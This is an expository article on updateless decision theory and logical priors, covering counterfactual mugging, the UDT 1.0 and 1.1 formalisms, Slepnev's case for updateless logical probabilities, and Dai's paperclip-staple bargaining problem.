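# Can an agent's logical prior be fixed in advance, and does that help specify values?

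## What are updateless decisions and logical priors?

An updateless decision is one that an agent bases on the beliefs it held before it learned anything, even where its later knowledge favours a different action. Updateless decision theory (UDT) is the view that an agent should make all its decisions this way. It should use its earliest beliefs to pick the best complete plan for everything it might observe, and then carry out that plan. The theory originated in 2009 on LessWrong, an internet forum on reasoning and artificial intelligence, and most of the primary literature consists of posts and comments there. A logical prior is a set of probabilities that an agent assigns to mathematical statements, such as "the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is even", before it has worked out which of them are true. UDT seems to require a logical prior once the agent's ignorance extends to mathematics.

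### Priors, updating and policies

In standard decision theory, an agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility. Utility is a number for how strongly the agent prefers an outcome, and an act's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability given the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. The walker gives rain a probability of 0.6. Taking the umbrella has a utility of 5 in any weather, since the walker stays dry but has something to carry. Leaving it at home has a utility of 0 in rain and 10 in sunshine, so its expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. Since 5 is greater than 4, the walker should take the umbrella.

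The 0.6 is part of the walker's prior, the probabilities an agent assigns before it has learned anything. When an agent learns something, it normally updates, replacing its probabilities with those conditional on what it has learned. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the rule that the new probability of a statement is the old probability of the statement and the evidence together, divided by the old probability of the evidence. Suppose the walker can look at the sky before leaving, and assigns a probability of 0.5 to a dark sky followed by rain, 0.1 to a dark sky without rain, 0.1 to a clear sky followed by rain and 0.3 to a clear sky without rain. A dark sky raises the probability of rain to 0.5 / 0.6, or about 0.83, and a clear sky lowers it to 0.1 / 0.4, or 0.25. If the sky is dark, leaving the umbrella is worth only about 1.7, against 5 for taking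 it, so the walker takes it. If the sky is clear, leaving the umbrella is worth 7.5, so the walker leaves it at home.

The walker could also decide the evening before by choosing a policy, a function that gives an action for every observation the agent might make. With two skies and two actions, there are four policies. Judged by the prior, always taking the umbrella is worth 5, never taking it 4, taking it only under a dark sky 6, and taking it only under a clear sky 3. The best policy gives the same actions that the updating walker chooses in the morning. The two methods agree because nothing the walker does under a dark sky affects what happens under a clear one, so the best policy combines the best action for each sky.

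An updateful agent chooses by its updated probabilities, while an updateless agent chooses by its prior, whatever it has learned since. In ordinary problems both make the same choices, and theorists have even used this agreement to argue for updating. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) reports Peter Hammond's result that only a fully Bayesian agent, one that maximises expected utility and updates by the rule above, can plan to follow whichever path through a series of choices looks best at the start. The case for updateless choice rests on other problems, in which what an agent receives after one observation depends on what it would have done after a different one.

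### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov set out the best-known problem of this kind in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, a perfectly honest being that can predict what people would do, tells an agent that it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, so Omega asks the agent for $100. Had it come up heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would pay the $100 after tails. The agent had not heard of the game before the toss, and it will never meet Omega again, so paying brings it nothing.

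If we treat dollars as units of utility, then before the toss an agent that would pay can expect 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. An agent that would refuse can expect $0, since it loses nothing after tails and receives nothing after heads. But an agent that has seen tails and updated gives heads a probability of zero. It values paying at −$100 and refusing at $0, so it refuses. Unlike in the umbrella example, the branches can't be evaluated separately, because the prize after heads depends on what the agent would do after tails. By updating on tails, the agent drops from its calculation the only branch in which it benefits from being an agent that pays.

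Nesov grants that paying looks absurd to someone who already knows the coin landed tails. An agent warned in advance could sign a contract with a third party to forfeit $1,000 if it doesn't pay Omega, and then even an updateful agent would pay the $100. Nesov's problem rules out such contracts, so whether the agent pays depends only on how it reasons when Omega asks.

The refusing agent is dynamically inconsistent. LessWrong's reference page *Updateless Decision Theory* defines a dynamically inconsistent agent as one that, given the opportunity to commit early, would in some cases strictly prefer a different choice from the one it makes in the moment. In the usual examples, the agent's desires change. A person who intends to rise early presses the snooze button at dawn, and Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast because he foresees that the sirens' song will change what he wants. In counterfactual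 mugging, the agent wants money throughout, and only its belief about the coin changes, which it revises correctly.

According to LessWrong, agents following either of the two leading decision theories refuse to pay after the coin lands tails, though they would agree to pay if asked early enough. Causal decision theory ranks acts by what they would bring about, and evidential decision theory ranks them by how good the news of one's performing them would be. For the causal theory, "early enough" means before Omega has taken whatever scan of the agent it uses for the prediction. If Omega predicts by running a simulation, even an updateful agent may pay, because it might suspect that it is the simulated copy, whose answer decides whether the real agent gets $10,000. The standard treatment assumes that the agent does not reason this way.

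The main argument for paying is that an agent that refuses, but expects to meet such problems, would have reason to rebuild itself into one that pays. It therefore lacks reflective consistency, which means having no wish to replace one's own way of deciding. A commenter under Nesov's post argued this more informally by supposing that Omega had instead come to say that it would have given you $10,000, but had predicted that you would refuse to pay after tails. You would wish you were the sort of person who pays, and the only way to be that sort of person is to pay when asked. Another commenter replied that the coin has landed, so the chances are no longer even, and that the game will not recur and paying cannot make the $10,000 any more likely.

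Both accept the arithmetic but disagree about whether the probabilities from before or after the toss should govern the choice, and about whether a loss that an agent could have avoided only by binding itself in advance counts against its way of deciding. Philosophers have argued over the second question in other cases. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne held in 2004 that a decision rule is not at fault if it leads agents to disaster only when they cannot bind themselves. Meacham (2009) rejected this defence in *Binding and Its Consequences*. If the defence holds, the updateful agent in counterfactual mugging is unlucky but has made no mistake.

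Resolute choice is an older, related view in the literature on sequences of choices. It holds that an agent should, in suitable circumstances, stick to the strategy it first judged best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that choosing against one's present preferences to follow an earlier plan seems to defy the notion of preference. A defender of updateless choice can reply that the agent's preferences are over whole policies and did not change when the coin landed. This answers the charge of incoherence, but it gives someone who doesn't already rank policies this way no reason to start.

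Whether paying is the best policy also depends on the prior. One commenter imagined a counterpart to Omega, "No-mega", which gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega and nothing to people who would have paid. Suppose the agent initially expects to meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. Paying is then worth (1 − p) × $4,950 and refusing is worth p × $10,000, so paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. (A commenter who worked this out got 9/29, or about 0.31, after entering the $100 as $1,000.) When Omega actually appears, an updateful agent can disregard No-mega. An updateless agent keeps giving No-mega its initial weight, so a badly chosen prior can cost it money long after the evidence has shown the prior to be wrong.

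### The updateless answer

Wei Dai turned the case for paying into a general procedure in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* dates Nesov's post to 19 March and Dai's to 13 August of that year, and notes that Dai was not yet using the name "updateless decision theory". Dai asks what an agent's decision algorithm should be, and describes the possible worlds as programs, some of which run that algorithm. When the algorithm receives an observation, it considers what each possible output would lead to in all these programs, and picks the output with the highest expected utility over the whole set. It never discards the worlds that its observation rules out or rescales the weights of the rest. In counterfactual mugging, the world in which the coin fell the other way therefore keeps its weight of one half, and the agent pays, provided it believes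 that Omega's prediction will match its choice. Later versions of the theory choose a whole policy at once.

An updateless agent keeps its prior fixed but responds to what it observes through its policy. Dai shows this with an urn of five red and five white balls. Someone draws the balls one at a time, and before each draw the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red, which is scored by a logarithmic rule. The agent looks for the function from past draws to predictions that has the best average score over every order in which the balls could come out. That function gives the share of red balls among those still in the urn, so the agent predicts 1/2 at first, 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two, as an updating agent would.

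### Mathematical facts as coins

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a statement whose truth or falsity follows from what one already knows but which one has not worked out. For example, the definition of pi determines whether its 10,000th decimal digit is even, but someone who has not computed the digit has no better reason to expect it to be even than odd, so 0.5 seems the sensible probability. Uncertainty about how a coin landed is different, because it comes from lacking information about the world. Ordinary probability theory does not allow for logical uncertainty, because its axioms give every logical truth a probability of 1, so an agent that obeyed them perfectly would never be unsure of a theorem. Dai called the handling of logical uncertainty an open problem and assumed for the time being that the agent has a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that supplies the missing probabilities.

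Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009) combines the two subjects by replacing the coin with the digit. Omega announces that the 10,000th digit is 8 and, because it is even, asks the agent for $100. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given $10,000 to an agent that pays when it is even. A mathematical fact used this way is called a logical coin. Before the agent computes the digit, a policy of paying has the same expected value as before, $4,950. Once the agent has computed the digit and updated on it, paying only loses $100.

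In the comments, Nesov called the logical case essentially the same as the original and leaned towards paying, though he was unsure whether the conclusion applies to people. He rejected the intuition that the cases differ because a physical coin could have landed the other way, whereas an odd 10,000th digit is a contradiction. A commenter challenged him by asking whether he would still pay if Omega replaced the digit with the number 0, and how anyone would compute what happens if 0 is odd.

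An updateless agent needs a logical prior to treat the digit as it treats the coin, and someone has to specify that prior. For uncertainty about the physical world, the universal prior is a standard candidate. It gives more weight to computable hypotheses that shorter programs can produce. But its definition assumes that each program's output is already known, so it doesn't provide a probability that the digit is even for an agent that hasn't yet run the program that prints pi.

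One question is whether an agent that decides updatelessly about coins must do the same about mathematics. Such an agent would go on acting as if a digit had an even chance of being odd, even after proving that the digit is 8. Vladimir Slepnev, another contributor to the forum, later argued for a prior that works this way.

The other question is whether fixing the prior helps specify the agent's values. In Dai's scheme, the agent's builder states its values as preferences about how a list of programs should run. Dai listed translating human preferences faithfully into that form as a second open problem. If the agent's preferences about each program don't depend on what happens in the others, they can be expressed by giving each program a probability and a utility function. The prior then describes part of what the agent cares about, because it sets how much each possible world counts. A logical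 prior would extend this to mathematics by fixing at the start how much weight the agent gives to cases it may later prove impossible. That might make the agent's values easier to specify, because they would range over a fixed set of possibilities, or it might only move the difficulty to choosing the prior.

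## How is updateless decision theory set up formally?

### World programs and execution histories

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai calls the agent's decision algorithm S. At each decision, S receives an input X, a string containing all the agent's memories and sensory data, and returns an output Y. Programs P1, P2, P3 and so on, called world programs, represent the possible worlds. A world program's execution history is the full record of what happens when it runs.

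McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, put this version, now known as UDT 1.0, into exact notation. Besides the list of programs, its builder has to specify:

- the set of inputs the algorithm might receive and the set of outputs it might return;
- for each world program, the execution histories it might produce, as far as the algorithm or its writers know;
- a utility function U, which gives a number to every sequence E = ⟨E1, E2, …⟩ containing one history for each program;
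- a "mathematical intuition" M, where M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the programs would produce exactly the histories in E if the algorithm returned Y on receiving X.

On receiving X, the algorithm computes the expected utility of every possible output,

EU(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) · U(E), summed over all sequences E,

and returns the output for which this is highest.

The mathematical intuition M must also cover programs that don't call S directly. A world program might call a different routine that always gives the same output as S, or one that returns only the first bit of that output. Choosing Y also determines what those routines return, and Dai calls such effects the logical consequences of the choice. Dai did not explain how M works. McAllister adds that M does not need access to the world programs' full source code, as long as it can give probabilities for how they would run.

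In counterfactual mugging, the list contains one program in which the coin lands heads and one in which it lands tails, and U gives each a weight of one half. (Dai's own code uses a single program with the coin as a parameter.) In the heads program, the money depends on the routine Omega uses to predict S, so M has to estimate how closely that routine's output follows the agent's choice. Paying is better whenever it raises the probability that Omega predicts payment by more than one percentage point, because it then adds more than 0.5 × 0.01 × $10,000 = $50 in the heads program and costs 0.5 × $100 = $50 in the tails program.

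The utility function covers whole sequences of histories because an agent may care about how different worlds compare or combine. A commenter on LessWrong gave the example of an agent that cares about the total amount of chocolate it gets in two worlds, P1 and P2. This agent behaves like an ordinary agent that thinks each world is equally likely. An agent that cares about the product of the two amounts has no such simple equivalent, because the value of more chocolate in P1 depends on how much there is in P2.

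### Choosing a whole policy

In February 2010 Dai described a problem that UDT 1.0 gets wrong. Omega tells the agent that it has just been copied and that the copies are numbered 1 and 2. Each copy sees its own number and chooses A or B without communicating with the other. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing otherwise.

Copy 1 has to work out what copy 2 will do if copy 1 chooses A. Suppose its mathematical intuition implies that copy 2 would also choose A. By symmetry, choosing B would imply that copy 2 chooses B, so both options look worthless. If choosing A instead implies that copy 2 chooses B, then by symmetry choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses A, and both options look worth $10. Copy 1 is then indifferent and might as well choose A, but copy 2 reasons the same way and also chooses A. Neither assumption leads the copies to choose differently.

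Dai's revision, UDT 1.1, compares whole policies before looking at the input. There are four policies here. Always choosing A and always choosing B both earn nothing, while the two policies that assign different options to different numbers earn $10 for each copy. The algorithm picks one of these two, say "A if 1, B if 2", and then applies it to its number. Both copies run the same calculation and break the tie the same way, so the copy given 1 chooses A and the copy given 2 chooses B. The fix therefore depends on the copies having the same program and the same preferences. Dai took the example as a sign that reasoning about correlated choices may not be enough to produce fair outcomes among agents whose programs or preferences differ.

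In a common notation, where w stands for a possible world and π for a policy, the rule is

π* = argmax over π of Σ P(w) · U(w, π), summed over all worlds w.

Here P(w) is the prior probability of world w, U(w, π) is the utility in that world if the agent follows policy π, and "argmax" selects the policy with the highest sum. When the agent observes o, it performs the action π*(o). McAllister writes the same rule with a mathematical intuition M(f, E) that takes a whole input-output mapping f instead of a single input and output. The algorithm can compute the best mapping before it receives any input, and afterwards only has to look up its outputs.

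UDT 1.0 can also fail by settling on a poor pattern of choices. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes an agent that chooses twice between a red and a green button. Before the second choice, it forgets the first, but it always knows which attempt it is on. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times and nothing for a mixture. Suppose the agent assigns probability p to choosing green on the other attempt and treats p as independent of its present choice. Green is then worth $10 × p and red is worth $5 × (1 − p), so the agent chooses red whenever p is below one third. UDT 1.1 compares the four policies and chooses green twice.

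*UDT1.01 The Story So Far* (Diffractor, 2024) explains this failure by treating the agent in each situation as a separate player in one large game. The players all want the same thing, but they can still reach an equilibrium where no player gains by changing its move alone, even though they would all gain by changing together. The agent avoids this by choosing its whole policy at once.

Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, give a general argument for choosing policies. An agent that compares all policies can always match an updating agent, because one available policy is to do whatever the updating agent would do after each observation, but an updating agent cannot always match the agent that compares policies. They treat this as one of two ideas in UDT. The other is that the agent should consider what follows if its algorithm returns a given output wherever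 it runs, which matters when the agent faces a copy of itself. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) also separates the two ideas. It classifies a theory as updateless if the theory selects the decision rule without conditioning on the observation, so causal and evidential decision theory both have updateless versions. The updateless causal theory still defects in an example where the updateless evidential theory cooperates.

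### The number of policies

A policy can assign any action to each possible observation, so |A| actions and |O| observations give |A|^|O| policies. The walker, with two actions and two skies, had four policies. With two actions and thirty observations, there are more than a billion.

The number of policies grows much faster if the agent acts repeatedly and can respond to everything it has seen so far, because each history of observations counts as a separate observation in the formula. *UDT1.01 The Story So Far* puts the number of policies for n steps at roughly |A|^(|O|^n), which is doubly exponential in n. For example, there are 1,023 histories of fewer than ten yes-or-no observations, so an agent with two actions has 2^1,023 policies to compare, or about 9 × 10^307. If its input can be arbitrarily long, there are infinitely many policies.

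A cleverer search does not help in general. For any policy, there is a possible environment that rewards the agent for following exactly that policy in every possible situation and punishes any departure. An agent that has to allow for all such environments can't rule out a policy without evaluating it. Describing a single environment of this general kind also takes doubly exponentially many numbers, since what happens next may depend on the agent's entire policy. Diffractor objects that UDT 1.1 uses all this information without learning any of it, because the information is included in the problem from the start with no explanation of where it came from.

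Demski and his co-authors accept that nobody could build a powerful agent that settles everything in one calculation. They ask whether an agent would want to change its own way of deciding. They prove that a UDT 1.1 agent would not, provided that the utility of a policy depends only on how the agent outwardly behaves. Any policy that involves self-modification then has an equally good counterpart that produces the same behavior without it. But they find this result unsatisfying, because such an agent never has to trust a later decision that it can't yet predict. They prefer to work with UDT 1.0, which evaluates one action at a time while uncertain of the rest. To prove a similar result for UDT 1.0, they have to assume either that the agent faces no coordination problem like the one with the buttons, or several narrower conditions, one of which limits each self-modification to a single future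 choice.

### Where the physical and logical priors enter

The short formula for UDT 1.1 hides one of its two sources of uncertainty. If we write h for an execution history and u(h) for its utility, the value of a policy is

EU(π) = Σ P(w) · Σ M(h | w, π) · u(h), summed first over histories and then over worlds.

P is the prior over physical worlds, covering matters such as how a coin lands or which laws of nature hold. M is the mathematical intuition, the probability that program w would produce history h if the agent followed π. For a program without randomness, an agent with unlimited computing power could work out which history results, and M would assign that history probability 1 and all others 0. A limited agent has to assign intermediate probabilities, and the probabilities it starts with, before doing the relevant calculations, are its logical prior.

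Dai's original version has no separate P. When the agent's preferences about each world are independent, the utility function includes the weights of the worlds, and M represents only mathematical uncertainty. This led to a disagreement on LessWrong over whether anyone has to supply M. One commenter said that M is part of the solution and that the agent should in principle be able to derive it. Another replied that wherever the agent remains uncertain about mathematics, the probabilities in M act as a prior. The first view may be right about the finished calculation, but an agent that acts before finishing still needs some initial probabilities.

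Neither P nor M in the formula depends on the observation o, which only determines which part of the chosen policy the agent carries out. An observation therefore tells the agent where it is among a fixed collection of possible worlds, which is called indexical information. In the words of *UDT1.01 The Story So Far*, "Observations are for locating yourself". An agent that sees tails learns that it is in the tails program, but the heads program is still on the list and runs in the same way.

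A proof gives the agent logical information about what the worlds on the list contain. If a world program branches on a digit of pi, a proof that the digit is even shows that one branch never runs. The commenter who set out this contrast argued that such a proof changes the value of every strategy, including strategies for situations the agent is not in. At the start, the agent could have foreseen how it would evaluate the strategies after each possible proof, but UDT has no rule for weighing those later evaluations against the first one. The commenter called this a new problem that breaks UDT's assumptions and leaned towards not paying in the logical version of counterfactual mugging. Another commenter suggested revising the list of worlds in light of the proof and passing it to a fresh copy of the algorithm. That agent would update on mathematics but remain updateless about observations.

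The contrast is greatest in the setting that Dai proposed as the default, which follows the physicist Max Tegmark's suggestion that every structure that exists mathematically also exists physically. The list then contains all mathematical structures, and all of them are real. The agent can be uncertain only about where it is and about mathematics itself, so it needs a way to handle logical uncertainty in every branch of mathematics.

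In practice the two kinds of information can arrive together. When Omega announces that the 10,000th digit is 8, the agent learns both a fact about pi and that Omega is asking it for money. It is also unclear what would count as an observation when an agent only thinks for longer. Demski and colleagues note that the agent's beliefs then change without any outside input, and that a list of the statements it now knows would not capture the change. They suggest replacing the observation with the agent's complete set of beliefs, so that a policy maps belief states to actions. But an agent that assigns probabilities to only finitely many statements at a time would then have to include a statement about its entire future set of beliefs, which would be far longer than any statement it currently considers.

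### A logical coin in the formalism

For a physical coin there are two world programs, and both run. For Nesov's logical coin there is only one, which computes the 10,000th digit of pi and continues differently depending on whether that digit is even. The two possibilities are therefore two candidate histories of the same program, and only M can give weight to both. The table shows what each policy earns.

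| Policy | Digit is even (true) | Digit is odd (impossible) | Expected value if M gives each 0.5 | Expected value if M gives "even" 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 | −$100 |
| Refuse when asked | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The last two columns apply the same formula with different values of M. If q is M's probability for an even digit, paying is worth (1 − q) × $10,000 − q × $100, which is positive as long as q is below about 0.99. So the agent must start with some probability on an odd digit, which a proof would rule out, but that probability can be far less than half.

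UDT as Dai and McAllister state it does not determine which of these columns to use. If the agent fixes M before computing the digit, it pays. If the agent has computed the digit by the time it compares policies, and M reflects all its reasoning up to then, it refuses. Requiring the agent to choose its policy before receiving any input does not determine the column either, because the agent might already have computed the digit from the definition of pi.

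One version of UDT has no logical prior. Soares and Fallenstein describe an algorithm that replaces the mathematical intuition with a search for proofs in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. The algorithm goes through a list of outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it checks each policy in turn for a proof that the environment yields that outcome if the agent follows the policy. It returns the first policy for which such a proof exists.

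They illustrate it with a blackmailer who has the agent's source code and can release a virus that costs the agent $150 million unless it pays $100 million. The blackmailer releases the virus only if confident that the agent will pay. The best outcome is losing nothing, and the algorithm refuses to pay because there is a proof that refusing leads to this outcome. There is no such proof for paying, because the blackmailer would foresee the payment and release the virus.

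With the logical coin, the same algorithm can prove that the digit is even. It then finds no proof that paying earns $10,000 but does find a proof that refusing leaves the agent with $0, so it refuses. This version is updateless about what it observes, but it assumes that the agent has access to every relevant proof, which no real machine could guarantee. It also can't handle environments with genuine chance, where no outcome follows with certainty from a policy. Soares and Fallenstein try to restore probabilities, but their attempt raises the question of what it means to suppose that an algorithm returns something it does not return.

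### Demski's decision problems

Abram Demski's *Coherent Care* (LessWrong, 27 February 2026) proposes a more abstract way of testing decision theories. A decision-point consists of an agent's beliefs, preferences and available actions. A decision procedure is a function that gives an action for every decision-point. A decision problem is a function, possibly involving chance, that takes a decision procedure and returns a utility and a record of what happened, called a world.

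The problem can call the procedure any number of times, on different decision-points, but it can't read the procedure's source code. In counterfactual mugging, the problem tosses a coin and, whether it lands heads or tails, calls the procedure on the decision-point where the agent has seen tails and Omega is asking for $100. If the coin landed tails, the problem carries out the procedure's answer. If it landed heads, the problem uses that answer to decide whether to give the agent $10,000. We can then score a procedure by its average utility, which is higher if it pays the $100.

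Some philosophers would reply that the two kinds of theory address different questions, with updateless theories used to find the best policy and updateful theories used to find the best action in a given situation. Demski disagrees. He thinks that a decision-point alone does not contain enough information to tell whether an agent could ever be in the situation described, and that it is unfair to criticise a theory for what it recommends in a situation its followers would never face.

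Demski's main example is the smoking lesion, in which a lesion makes people more likely both to smoke and to develop cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Causal decision theory recommends smoking to someone who enjoys it. But if everyone in the problem follows causal decision theory, they all smoke with or without the lesion, and smoking no longer indicates cancer. The statistics given to the agent are then wrong for agents like it. Demski calls a problem calibrated for a decision procedure if the agent's expectations match what happens when agents use that procedure in the problem.

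Demski offers two versions of this condition, which favour different theories. Observation-calibration allows a predictor to ask what the agent would do after an observation that never occurs. Counterfactual mugging meets this condition, and UDT gives the best results on problems that do. Subjective-state calibration also requires the agent's beliefs to be accurate when the predictor is only imagining the agent. The imagined agent must then know that it might be imaginary, which gives even an updateful agent a reason to pay. Demski prefers the first version because it seems to cover more problems, though he can imagine being persuaded that the two are equally expressive.

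The philosopher David Lewis opposed requirements of this kind. On Demski's reading, Lewis wanted a decision theory to give correct advice even to agents who are slightly irrational, particularly in their beliefs about themselves. Demski answers that an agent's designer has no reason to build in such flaws deliberately. He grants that real agents can be badly mistaken about their circumstances, and would give up calibration only in exchange for guarantees about how well an agent learns.

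Demski also admits that his definition reveals a weakness in UDT. UDT identifies a best procedure for each observation-calibrated problem, but not a single procedure that is best for all of them. The procedure receives only the agent's current state, whereas UDT requires the prior. For example, suppose that Omega's coin lands tails half the time in one problem and 999 times in 1,000 in another, and that the agent's state after the toss records only that the coin landed tails. Paying gains $4,950 on average in the first problem and loses $89.90 in the second. No rule that depends on that state alone can be best in both problems, so the procedure must already contain the right prior.

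Causal and evidential decision theory do not need this extra information, although the causal theory does require information about what causes what. Demski regards this difference as a real drawback of UDT, and sees the choice of which mathematical truths to include in the prior as one of the main philosophical questions for UDT's supporters. The drawback is small for an agent whose design already includes a prior, but greater if the agent may later acquire concepts that its original prior could not express. One remedy he mentions is to store the prior alongside the updated beliefs as part of the agent's state, where it could change too. This leads to a form of open-minded updatelessness, the view that an agent may revise its prior when it conceives of new possibilities.

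## Why would an agent fix its beliefs about mathematics in advance?

### Slepnev's argument

UDT as Dai stated it does not settle whether an agent should pay Omega once it has computed the digit. Vladimir Slepnev argued in *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) that the agent should pay, and that it therefore seems to need a logical prior that never changes. He imagines someone designing an agent without yet knowing whether the millionth digit of pi is even. The agent will later face a counterfactual mugging that uses this digit in place of the coin, with Omega asking for $100 if the digit is even. By then the agent will have enough computing power to compute the digit.

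The designer gives even and odd a probability of one half each. Paying is the better policy under those probabilities, so the designer wants the agent to pay even when it has a proof that the digit is even. But a powerful enough agent may find it as obvious that the digit is even as that 2 + 2 = 4, and Omega might as well be asking it for $100 because 2 + 2 = 4.

Slepnev's argument that the agent should pay anyway concerns agents that write other agents. A comment under Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012) sets it out in steps:

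1. A good decision theory always does what the agent would have precommitted to doing.
2. We can model precommitment as a decision in which an agent writes its own successor.
3. Suppose an agent has to write a program, P, that will face counterfactual mugging with a logical coin. The agent can't compute the digit, but P can. The agent receives whatever P earns.
4. Only one thing about P matters, which is whether it pays when asked. Writing P therefore means supplying a single bit.
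5. Supplying that bit is equivalent to accepting or declining a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even.
6. An agent that can bet on digits of pi will accept, so it will write a P that pays. By the first step, it should also pay when it faces Omega itself, even if it can compute the digit by then.

An agent that would refuse to pay after computing the digit is not reflectively consistent because, given the chance beforehand, it would replace itself with a program that pays. According to the comment, the agent's initial uncertainty about mathematics should therefore be "frozen" into its utility function. Slepnev describes the result as a prior that encodes the creator's "logical degrees of caring", meaning how much weight the agent gives to each way mathematics might have turned out. He calls this a very tall order, since the agent would keep accepting bargains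 that help copies of itself in impossible worlds. He also warns that his post is speculative and probably confused.

The argument requires an agent to pay only over mathematical facts that were uncertain when its designer made the choice, even if they become obvious later. A designer who already knows that 2 + 2 = 4 would decline a bet against it, and so would not want the agent to pay if Omega used that sum as its coin. A commenter under Dai's post wrote that someone who knows the first digit of pi but not the millionth should precommit based on that knowledge.

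The steps also cover only one bet at a time. To get a complete logical prior, we would have to repeat them for every mathematical statement that someone might use as a coin, and the argument doesn't guarantee that the resulting odds would be consistent with each other. Slepnev left open what a formal logical prior could look like. According to the comment that lists the steps, they may only show how strange it is to represent logical uncertainty by probabilities.

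### Dai's bargaining problem

Slepnev was responding to the problem in Dai's post, where a second agent takes the place of the predictor. An agent that cares only about the number of paperclips wakes up, and Omega tells it that the millionth digit of pi is odd. The agent checks and gets the same answer. Omega has let the digit determine both who controls the universe and what the universe can produce.

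| Millionth digit of pi | Who gets control | Possible paperclips | Possible staples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd (as calculated) | The paperclip maximiser | 10^10 | 10^20 |
| Even | A staple maximiser | 10^20 | 10^10 |

The staple maximiser now asks for control. It argues that, before the paperclip maximiser knew the digit, it would have wanted to commit to a deal in which each would hand control to the other. The deal offered a one-half chance of 10^20 paperclips, which is ten billion times better than a one-half chance of 10^10.

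Dai finds both answers awkward. If the staple maximiser is right, it seems agents should honour every deal they would have made without the logical facts they now know. It is then unclear where to stop, because they could also ask what they would have agreed to without knowing the first digit of pi, or that 1 + 1 = 2. Dai also asks whether, if the staple maximiser is wrong, the paperclip maximiser should have refused the deal even before it knew the digit, when the deal looked enormously favourable.

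In a more practical version of the problem, two people are building an AI together and have to agree on its goals. They don't know how powerful it will be or how efficiently it could serve each of them. They could agree now on a weighted average of their utility functions, although the weights will probably look wrong later. Or they could program in both utility functions and let the AI work out a fair compromise when it knows more. The staple maximiser's reasoning suggests that they should instead bargain as if they knew even less than they do.

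Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) raises a similar issue about agreements made around the time of a possible intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid AI progress. It argues that some mutually beneficial deals depend on shared uncertainty about the future, so waiting could forfeit much of their expected value. Many people think, by contrast, that humanity should put off lasting agreements until it has learned more and reflected on its values. Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* gives a simple case of a deal that depends on uncertainty (EDT is evidential decision theory). Alice and Bob each have a 50% chance of gaining power, and both benefit from agreeing that whoever gains it will help the other. Once they know who has it, that person no longer has a reason to agree.

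People in these situations don't need a logical prior if they can sign an agreement before they learn the answer. Dai's paperclip maximiser can't, because it learns the digit as soon as it wakes up. It can benefit from the deal only if it decides as though it had already agreed, and only if the staple maximiser would have done the same if the digit had been even.

A commenter under Dai's post initially argued that the paperclip maximiser should keep control. On this view, agents in different possible worlds should coordinate using whatever they all know. Both maximisers can calculate the digit, so they would choose a plan that favours the world where the digit is odd. The staple maximiser has nothing to offer in that world, so the paperclip maximiser can "take the whole pie".

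The reply was a version of Slepnev's argument. Suppose that Omega had explained the situation before the agent could compute the digit, and had offered to replace the agent with one that would hand over control. Accepting gives a one-half chance of the much larger number of paperclips, so an agent that plans to keep control would choose to become one that hands it over. The exchange ended inconclusively, and one participant changed sides more than once. It seemed wrong to that participant that learning the digit makes the game worth less, whatever the digit is.

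### Replies to the argument

According to one claim, writing P comes down to a single bit, which is whether P pays or refuses when Omega asks for money. Omega asks only if the digit is even, so P can infer this from the request, and its author gains nothing by having P compute the digit and answer accordingly. One commenter replied that P should refuse, because P receives the request only if the world where paying would have earned $10,000 does not exist.

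This reply depends on the difference between observations, which only locate an agent among possible worlds, and proofs, which show what those worlds contain. The commenter on Slepnev's post who made this distinction also compared learning a mathematical fact to resolving uncertainty about one's own utility function. An agent that discovered it had been mistaken about what it values would normally act on the discovery.

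The objection gives P a reason to refuse, but it doesn't give P's author a reason to write a program that refuses. The author doesn't know the digit, so they can't tell whether Omega will ask P for money or offer it the prize, and by their estimate the bet is still favourable. Anyone who accepts the objection must therefore accept that an agent may reason correctly and still be one that its earlier self would have replaced.

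A participant in the same thread thought people were answering two different questions. A logical prior is very likely the right answer to the question of what kind of AI to write, but Dai was asking which decision theory he himself should follow, which seemed much harder. A designer can be glad to have built an agent that pays and still not accept that paying is rational for someone in the agent's position. The two questions are more alike for a person who thinks about the problem before meeting Omega, since that person is in effect designing their future self, but they still differ for an agent that first considers the problem when it already has the proof.

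There is also no general proof that agents should do what they would have precommitted to doing. When someone in the thread asked for one, another participant replied that a universe might punish agents for precommitting, and that no strategy is best in every possible universe. The questioner then suggested that precommitting might still be best unless the universe punishes precommitting specifically. Other hard cases arise when the agent knows more than Omega does. One defender granted that the principle may not be provably ideal but thought it much better than the alternatives.

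The case for paying also depends on how Omega selects the digit, as commenters on both posts pointed out. If Omega picks the position at random, 0.5 is a reasonable estimate, much as it is for a coin flip. If Omega searches for a position where the digit is even so that it can collect $100, whoever wrote P should not have estimated 0.5. A logical prior for such problems therefore has to account for how someone might choose the mathematical question, as well as how hard the question is.

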